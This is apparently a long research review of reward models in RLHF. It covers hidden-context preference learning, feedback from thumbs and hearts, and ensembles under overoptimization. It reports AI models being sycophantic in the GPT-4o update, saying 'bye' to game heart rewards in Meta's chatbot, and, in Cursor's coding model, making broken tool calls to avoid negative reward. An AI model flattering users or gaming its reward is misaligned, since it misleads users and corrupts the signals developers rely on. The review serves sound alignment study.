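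The test set had 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe reply and one jailbroken reply from ChatGPT or Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the jailbroken reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons on which the reward model scores the human-preferred reply higher.

### Judging a reply by its low end

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of scores for each reply, as the reward models of Zhang and colleagues do. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the other assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture variation caused by hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data.

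A cautious developer can then rank replies by the low end of their score ranges. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. If the stop-sign article has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the article has the higher mean. But the refusal ranks first under the cautious rule because its 1st percentile is −0.7, compared with −2.5 for the article.

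| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

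Predicting a range helped only when replies were ranked by its low end. When they were ranked by the mean, both versions preferred jailbroken replies more often than the ordinary reward model did. In the version with ten scores, switching from the mean to the low end cut the number of jailbroken replies that won from 60 to 25, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. That version's helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

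The predicted ranges can also warn a developer that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = variance between replies' mean scores / (that variance + average variance within a reply's range)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. For the version with a mean and spread, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the version with ten scores, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had their lowest r² on the combined labels, but no single threshold identifies mixed criteria across versions, since 0.53 came from the combined labels in one and from the harmlessness labels alone in the other.

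The jailbreak rate measures how a reward model scores replies that already exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the cautious score, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a chatbot would learn to produce harmful replies for which the predicted range is too narrow.

The method also doesn't prioritize safety. Refusals divide raters too, because those looking for helpfulness dislike them. Refusals won more often at the low end because the reward model predicted a wider range of scores for many jailbroken replies. Judging replies by their low-end scores would also count against both answers to the PostgreSQL prompt, even though each suits one group of users well, and might favour a bland reply that nobody strongly dislikes. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) proposes a similar penalty for replies with a substantial chance of a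 low score.

### A set of reward functions instead of a range

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate range for each option doesn't record which raters like which options. Suppose one group values options X and Y at 2 each and Z at 0, while a second group of equal size values X and Y at 0 and Z at 2. All three options have the same range, because half the raters give 2 and half give 0. But a robot that does X and then Y gives the first group 4 and the second group nothing, whereas one that does Y and then Z gives each group 2. Distributional preference learning can't tell these two plans apart. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters less for a chatbot reply judged on its own.

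Their method keeps a whole set of reward functions, each of which should represent one consistent point of view. It looks for functions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate does at least as well on every comparison and better on some. The search starts from a pool of random candidates and repeats these steps:

1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that rank the first pair as the rater did, then go on to the next pair. If no remaining candidate gets a pair right, skip that pair.
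3. Stop when one candidate is left, or choose at random among those that remain, and copy the chosen candidate into a new pool.
4. When the new pool is full, change each candidate slightly at random and start again.

If a helpfulness vote comes early in the order, the survivor tends to favour helpfulness, and later votes that contradict it have no effect. Another random order may produce a survivor that favours harmlessness. The pool can therefore contain both kinds of survivor without the program ever identifying which votes belong together.

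Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this in several settings, including a small grid world where some raters wanted the agent to leave by the top door and others by the bottom. Their method produced policies for both doors. A comparison method, which trained many policies separately on the pooled votes, failed to serve one of the groups. They also applied their search to the final layer of the Llama-2-7B reward model from Siththaranjan and colleagues, and the search took under an hour on one graphics processor. Ranking replies by the average across the set let jailbroken replies win 17.6% of the time, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Ranking by the 10th percentile lowered those figures to 15.0% and 65.7%.

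The best cautious result from distributional preference learning, 13.4%, beats 15.0% by only three prompts out of 187, so the test can't show which of the two methods is better. But the Pareto-optimal set did much better without any caution. Keeping a set of reward functions was not enough by itself. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, an older method, also keeps many reward functions but weights them by how well they fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and its jailbreak rate was 28.3%. Using its low end barely changed that rate and reduced helpfulness accuracy to about 50%.

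The proof that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal assumes noiseless votes. With real votes, a careless mistake that comes early in the random order can eliminate good candidates, just as a sincere minority view can. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires the share of reward functions that score a reply higher than the alternative to match the share of raters who preferred it, which would limit the influence of rare votes.

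### Giving the reward model the missing criterion

When the developer knows which question each rater answered, as in HH-RLHF, they don't need to infer the conflict from the votes. They can train separate models for helpfulness and harm and combine them explicitly. Safe-RLHF does this, but in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) a policy trained with it still gave unsafe replies to 86 of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test. A policy trained with a new harm model and a fixed penalty for unsafe replies gave unsafe replies to 17. In a separate test, human judges rated 57.0% of Safe-RLHF's replies as safe. Replacing only the harm model raised this to 71.0%, replacing only the way training used its scores raised it to 67.5%, and replacing both raised it to 91.5%. So a developer who separates the criteria still has to measure harm well and give it enough weight.

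Another option is to include the criterion in the reward model's input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues propose this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) as an alternative to distributional preference learning, which shows that a choice depends on something unseen but doesn't resolve the choice. They built over 20,000 examples in which changing the criterion reverses the preference. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the criterion determines whether an essay on nutrition and history is preferred to one on the food industry.

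Without the criterion, every model scored close to 50%, as it should. With it, an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 86.7%, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1%, and a version of the smaller model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had written the examples to be easy to judge once the criterion was known, so the 98.5% overstates the trained model's ability. On 222 human comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, adding the criterion raised the trained model's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.9%, a gain of about seven correct answers.

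Reward models can also fail to follow the added text. Pitis and colleagues gave several models an instruction saying that the user wanted examples of bad replies, so worse replies should score higher. The scores from one of them, UltraRM, still matched people's ordinary preferences on 71.9% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot replies, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. The specially trained model's scores matched on 51.8%, but a model that followed the instruction would have matched on far less than half. A developer who adds a safety criterion in words may therefore get much the same pooled score as before.

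Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained Qwen3-8B to read a written principle, reason about a group of replies, and then score and rank them. They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. The trained model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training and 67.4% for a version trained and tested without the principles. Four large language models supplied the correct rankings and people checked them, so the test partly measures agreement with those models.

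A clear principle also helped against the familiar exploit of using length and formatting to raise a reply's score. In the hard part of the RM-Bench test, the reward model has to prefer a short, correct reply to a longer, better formatted one that is wrong. With a principle that put accuracy before style, the model from Yu and colleagues was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 52.6% for Skywork-Reward, a conventional reward model.

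Yu and colleagues also trained a chatbot policy with this reward, using 2,000 prompts and one written principle. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and answer safe requests. After training, the policy refused slightly fewer safe requests and still refused most unsafe ones. This is more direct evidence than a reward model's jailbreak rate, although it comes from a single case study.

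Someone still has to supply the right principle. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models' judgements barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but improved considerably with a filtered selection of principles.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines several reward functions, weighting each according to a written description of what the user wants. The method first trains the functions on pooled votes, then uses 50 examples per criterion to train a small network that sets the weights. On the test examples from Pitis and colleagues, accuracy rose from 65.9% with a single reward function to 82.2% with the full method. Some of that gap reflects a weak baseline. When both were trained on a larger, general dataset, the single function scored 80.0% on the same test and the full method scored 81.1%.

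If nobody has written the criterion down, a model may be able to infer it from a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues tried this with five invented users. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each user from up to 32 of their choices, and the reward model used the profile to predict further choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 76.2% with the inferred profile and 80.3% with the true one. For one user, though, the inferred profile raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and the true profile raised it only to 67.2%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also tries to infer the criterion from a person's earlier choices.

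## Thumbs-up and heart reactions as a reward

The raters for HH-RLHF at least had a question to answer, but nobody asks chatbot users to judge a reply by any particular standard when they press a thumbs-up or heart button. The click is a reaction to language, but it contains no words for a developer to interpret. The reward model receives the conversation and the click, while the user's reason is hidden context. Companies still train on this data because it comes from people who use the product, and no annotator has to be paid.

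### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

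OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.7. If thumbs make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.56. At 50%, the flattering answer comes out ahead, with 0.60 to the frank answer's 0.55. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gave no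 weights in either of its two accounts.

OpenAI could directly observe that the model had become more sycophantic, that the update contained the new signal, and that its tests had missed the problem. It was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had a combined effect. It "believed" they had weakened the primary signal, and thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the change that signal caused.

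Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of their measures, and a policy trained to earn thumbs-up would tend to do well on that measure whether or not its answers were better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users seemed to like it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

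OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures would help catch a sycophantic model after training. OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, which would change the reward itself.

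### What a thumbs-up can mean

If the user with the restaurant plan gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up, they may mean that its figures were correct, its advice was useful, its tone was kind or it agreed with them, but the label is the same in each case. If agreeable answers get more thumbs-up than equally accurate frank ones, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and more clicks reinforce this. Pan and colleagues' correction for noisy likes would not separate these meanings, because it assumes that each answer is either good or bad.

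A missing thumbs-down is also hard to interpret. In user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs buttons when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When an answer seemed harmful, some skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

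Users can also approve of answers that harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to find conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. People choose whether to leave feedback, so the conversations in this data may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some users may really want to hand decisions over.

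### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much heart reactions counted. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart by holding a finger on a reply, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand.

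Han and colleagues chose hearts because there were enough of them, they were clearly positive, and users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up. But a heart doesn't show what the user liked about a reply. When Han and colleagues read replies that had received hearts, they found encouraging messages, facts that users took to be correct, and friendly goodbyes.

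To build the reward model, they labelled a million replies 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 otherwise. They included extra replies with hearts to bring these to 10% of the data. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. The zeros are weak evidence of dislike, since most users never react at all. Even so, the reward model separated the two groups well on new conversations, with an AUROC of 0.85. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions also had a correlation of 0.95 with each version's effect on the heart rate in live tests. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals.

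Han and colleagues therefore combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. They kept those two weights at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety test | Replies containing "bye" |
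|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the version with a weight of 0.1 runs from under 1% to about 19%, so its true gain may be very small.

The goodbyes were reward hacking. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often add a heart as they leave a conversation they enjoyed, so a goodbye can accompany satisfaction without causing it. The policy learned to say goodbye, and at a weight of 0.3 it answered a series of unclear messages with repeated goodbyes.

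Han and colleagues classed only this version as visibly hacking the reward. But the version with a weight of 0.1 already said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

To guard against a more familiar exploit, Han and colleagues had checked that the reward model did not strongly favour long replies, and average reply length changed by no more than 2%. But many of the replies the reward model scored highly were farewells. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a "bye" in the middle of a conversation would get no reward, but they did not test this.

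### What users write next

A user who responds to an answer with "make it shorter" shows both that they were dissatisfied and why. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared such messages with thumbs in the records of 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. A language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, whereas developers had pressed a thumb on only 0.6%. The two signals tended to agree on the 32 turns that had both. The sample is small, but the agreement suggests that tone, like a thumb, mostly measures how the user felt. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

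Sentiment in text is also harder to read than a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, complaint or neither. Two of them agreed fairly well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74), but GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels only 55% of the time.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' written replies in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were complaints, 1% were praise and the rest gave no explicit verdict. A language model sorted messages by how satisfied the user seemed, which produced 186,000 training examples. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where wrong answers are long or polished, the larger of two versions was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for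 the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users tend to complain about wordy answers that are wrong, which would make their feedback harder to exploit through style.

But users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without that correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Users may state clearly what they want in these complaints, so interpreting the text more accurately would not solve the problem. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise chatbots for complying with improper requests, including jailbreaks.

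### How far a complaint applies

A written complaint shows what went wrong more clearly than a thumbs-down does, but it doesn't show whether the next user would want the same change. Peng and colleagues' reward model reduces each message to a level of satisfaction, which avoids this question but discards the user's reason.

Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to include the user's complaint when generating training data. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and trained two small language models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, where requests are longer and more detailed, it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible explanation is that complaints reveal wishes users had left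 unstated, so a model trained on replies that address them may learn to guess at such wishes even when the request is complete.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into parts and judge each part against the original request. Correcting a wrong fact is a fix because every good answer would need it, while asking for a kitchen analogy is an optional refinement. In real conversations, their program classed 19% of the parts as fixes and 43% as refinements, and found no reliable direction in the remaining 38%. Only fixes change the model's default behaviour, while a second component learns when a refinement is worth adding. Putting both into the default lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.7% to 67.6%. Some of their other experiments used simulated users, who are easier to learn from. Feedback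 was fully usable in 97% of simulated tasks, compared with 50% of real ones.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. They show the language model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its original reply:

signal = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)]

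If a user asks for a plain yes or no and then objects to an added explanation, the words of the explanation become less probable, and training discourages them. If the next message changes the subject, the signal stays close to zero. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 83.9% to 85.0%. However, the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

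In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its replies using users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Without quality filtering, the model gained 2.5 points on a test based on real users' requests and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With filtering, it gained 23.4 and 17.7 points. The filter used a conventional reward model to discard rewrites that scored worse than the original, so much of the benefit depended on the kind of proxy reward that policies have learned to exploit.

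A policy can also learn to avoid feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on live users' responses. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But training originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to open a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never received a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures. It also changed the reward for edits, which stopped the share of replies with edits from falling.

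## Ensembles of reward models, with random and with shared errors

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because one reward model scored farewells too highly. Training five reward models on the same heart reactions and combining their scores would have prevented this only if some of the five had scored farewells lower. An ensemble helps when its members make different errors, which tend to cancel out or at least show up as disagreement, but an error that every member makes remains in the combined score.

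### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores for one answer into a single reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores
- the mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. The minimum and the variance rule both produce a pessimistic reward, because they lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it.

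In the invented scores below, λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 9, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 1.08 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.92 |
| B, if all five overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

B wins under the mean, but A wins under the minimum and the variance rule. B's scores have a variance of 6.64, so the variance rule subtracts 3.32 from its mean. If λ were below about 0.21, B would also win under the variance rule. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

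Four models score answer C at 8 and one scores it at 2. Taking the minimum ranks C below A because of that one low score, even if the score is wrong, so this kind of caution can mean passing over a better answer. The variance rule still ranks C above A.

In the last row, all five models give B a 9. With no disagreement to penalise, every rule picks B, however bad it actually is.

### Labels flipped at random

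Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

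Each ensemble contained five proxies of the same size, trained on the same data, including the flipped labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. This alone made the members disagree. They disagreed much more when the labels were noisy, likely because each network fit the wrong labels differently.

Best-of-n sampling used values of n up to 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the single proxies' average when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

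The mean fails because one model's very high score can pull the average up, and a search through thousands of answers will find the ones where this happens. The reinforcement learning results fit that explanation. With noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean moved towards answers that the models scored more differently, and the spread between their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. Under the variance rule, the spread grew by only about 20%.

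In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of τ = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed τ = 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold score. With an ensemble, a policy could therefore follow the learned reward much more freely before overoptimizing. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, training to the end multiplies its odds against the other by e^0.5, or about 1.6, at τ = 0.2, and by e^10, or about 22,000, at τ = 0.01.

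Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. The gains from ensembling persisted with more training data and with larger proxy reward models, including some almost as large as the policy.

This is good evidence about one kind of error, where labels are flipped regardless of the answers' content. Real annotators, however, disagree more about some prompts than others, as the split votes over the PostgreSQL prompt showed.

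### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels instead of simulated ones and found smaller benefits. They tested three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing conversations from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from people's comparisons for the first two tasks, and from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another for the news task.

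A reward model is usually a language model that has been pretrained on a huge body of general text and then fine-tuned to score answers. Because pretraining is expensive, developers normally fine-tune every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

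The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest, at 3 billion parameters, predicted 71.4% of human choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation across models of only 0.8 points. But when one model picked the answers it scored highest from many samples, models from the same pretraining run also scored those answers highly, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower. This gap remained at larger model sizes. On the Reddit and conversation tasks, two models from different runs disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best.

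The human comparisons cover ordinary answers but underspecify how to score unusual ones. Scores for unusual answers depend partly on what a reward model learned in pretraining, so models with the same pretraining tend to score them similarly. Five such models can all favour the same odd answers while appearing to be independent checks on one another.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the Reddit summary chosen by best-of-n sampling beat one from the starting policy, when the ensembles used the largest reward models and averaged their scores.

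| Reward used to select the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

A still larger T5 reward model, the gold model, determined the winners. It was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models, so it might have shared some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons, as a judge. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the policies trained with reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from the starting policy. A gold model that shares its training data with the proxies can thus make an ensemble look safer than it is.

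The choice of rule mattered less than in the earlier experiment. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where random variation between models was probably a bigger part of the problem. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, random flipping had made that variation large, which may be why caution helped so much there.

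Taking the minimum also works only if the reward models' scores share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the gaps between a model's scores, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do. That model would then always supply the minimum, and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

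### Mistakes that every member made

Even the ensembles with different pretraining rewarded some bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on these ensembles and measured how the answers changed.

| Task | In the human comparisons | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | About 8% of answers were lists, whether people preferred or rejected them | About half were lists |
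| Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more | Length doubled, and so did the amount copied from the post |
| News summaries | – | Summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers |

Policies trained on each member alone developed the same habits, so there was little disagreement for any combining rule to act on. In the news task, a policy can easily avoid contradicting the article by saying less. None of the reward models penalized this, and ensembles helped very little. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a known weakness of ensembles, whose members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to the training data but can agree confidently, and wrongly, about cases far from it.

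The two kinds of mistake in the table seem to have different causes. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. They showed no preference for lists, so the reward models must have learned to favor lists some other way.

Reward models often share errors that come from their labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators systematically favour long answers and flattering ones, and every model trained on their choices can learn the same bias. Models can also amplify such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. When researchers varied each one in isolation, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of tests. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

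Pretraining is another source of shared errors. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. When the same developer used the same preference data to train a reward model built on Meta's Llama, it scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

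Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data, using up to 106,000 comparisons. They needed roughly 100,000 to close most of the gap between Llama and Gemma on the values they measured, and the gap between either of these and Alibaba's Qwen remained. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that they are slightly biased towards text written by the language model they were built on, whatever data they learned from. If a developer builds the policy and all five reward models on the same language model, the whole ensemble may share that bias.

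Mixing language models from different companies should therefore make an ensemble more varied, probably more than changing the random seed does. It would not reduce biases that come from the labels.

### What averaging converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, turn this observation into a theorem. Imagine training a reward model again and again, with a new random seed each time. Let r̄ be the average score an answer would get over all possible training runs. An ensemble of n models gives the answer

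R_n = (r₁ + … + r_n) / n

The theorem compares two policies, one trained on R_n and the other on r̄, each solved exactly under the same KL penalty. As n grows, the difference between their expected true rewards shrinks at a rate of 1/√n or faster, so quadrupling the ensemble's size halves the bound on that difference.

A large enough ensemble does as well as the true reward would if r̄ equals the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, the ensemble converges just as reliably to the policy that the biased reward produces. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this to explain what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

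The KL penalty determines how much a leftover error matters. Under the exact solution, overrating an answer by x points multiplies its odds by e^(x/τ). Suppose the models' random errors are independent and typically 1 point each, and τ is 0.25. The table compares how much a typical leftover error and a 1-point error shared by all the models distort the odds of one answer.

| Models in the ensemble | Distortion from a typical random error | Distortion from a shared error |
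|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 55 times |
| 5 | 6 times | 55 times |
| 20 | 2.4 times | 55 times |

At τ = 1, the shared error would multiply the odds by only 2.7. If a developer lowers the penalty because the ensemble seems trustworthy, any shared error becomes much more damaging.

The theorem gives little guidance on how many models to use, because its bound includes a constant that can grow exponentially as τ falls. For rewards between −1 and 1 and τ = 0.25, the constant could be as large as 12,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles, so the support for this part of their work is only mathematical.

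### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If five models all score an answer at 9, it may be worth 9, or it may be worth 2 with a shared error of 7. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. The proof extends this to every answer at once by moving any amount from "quality" to "shared error", which leaves the observed scores unchanged.

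In a simple version of their analysis, each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, an error shared by all J models, and an error of that model's own. If these errors are independent, then

variance of the ensemble's error = V_shared + V_own / J

expected disagreement = V_own × (J − 1) / J

where V_shared and V_own are the variances of the two kinds of error. The shared error does not appear in the second formula at all. Two invented ensembles of five models show how misleading disagreement can be.

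| | V_shared | V_own | Disagreement | Variance of the ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome ensemble | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Harmonious ensemble | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

One ensemble's members disagree an eighth as much as the other's, but the variance of its error is five times as large. A developer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore choose the worse one.

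Optimisation then looks for the answers with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab show that when a program picks the best of K answers by their mean score, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

Here v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and it excludes any offset shared by all answers to the prompt. For the best of 32 answers, the bound is about 2.4 points for the ensemble whose members disagree more and 5.3 for the one whose members agree more. For the best of 12,500, the bounds are about 3.9 and 8.8.

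Correlated errors also mean that an ensemble is effectively smaller than it looks. If every model's error has the same variance and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then J models reduce random error only as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

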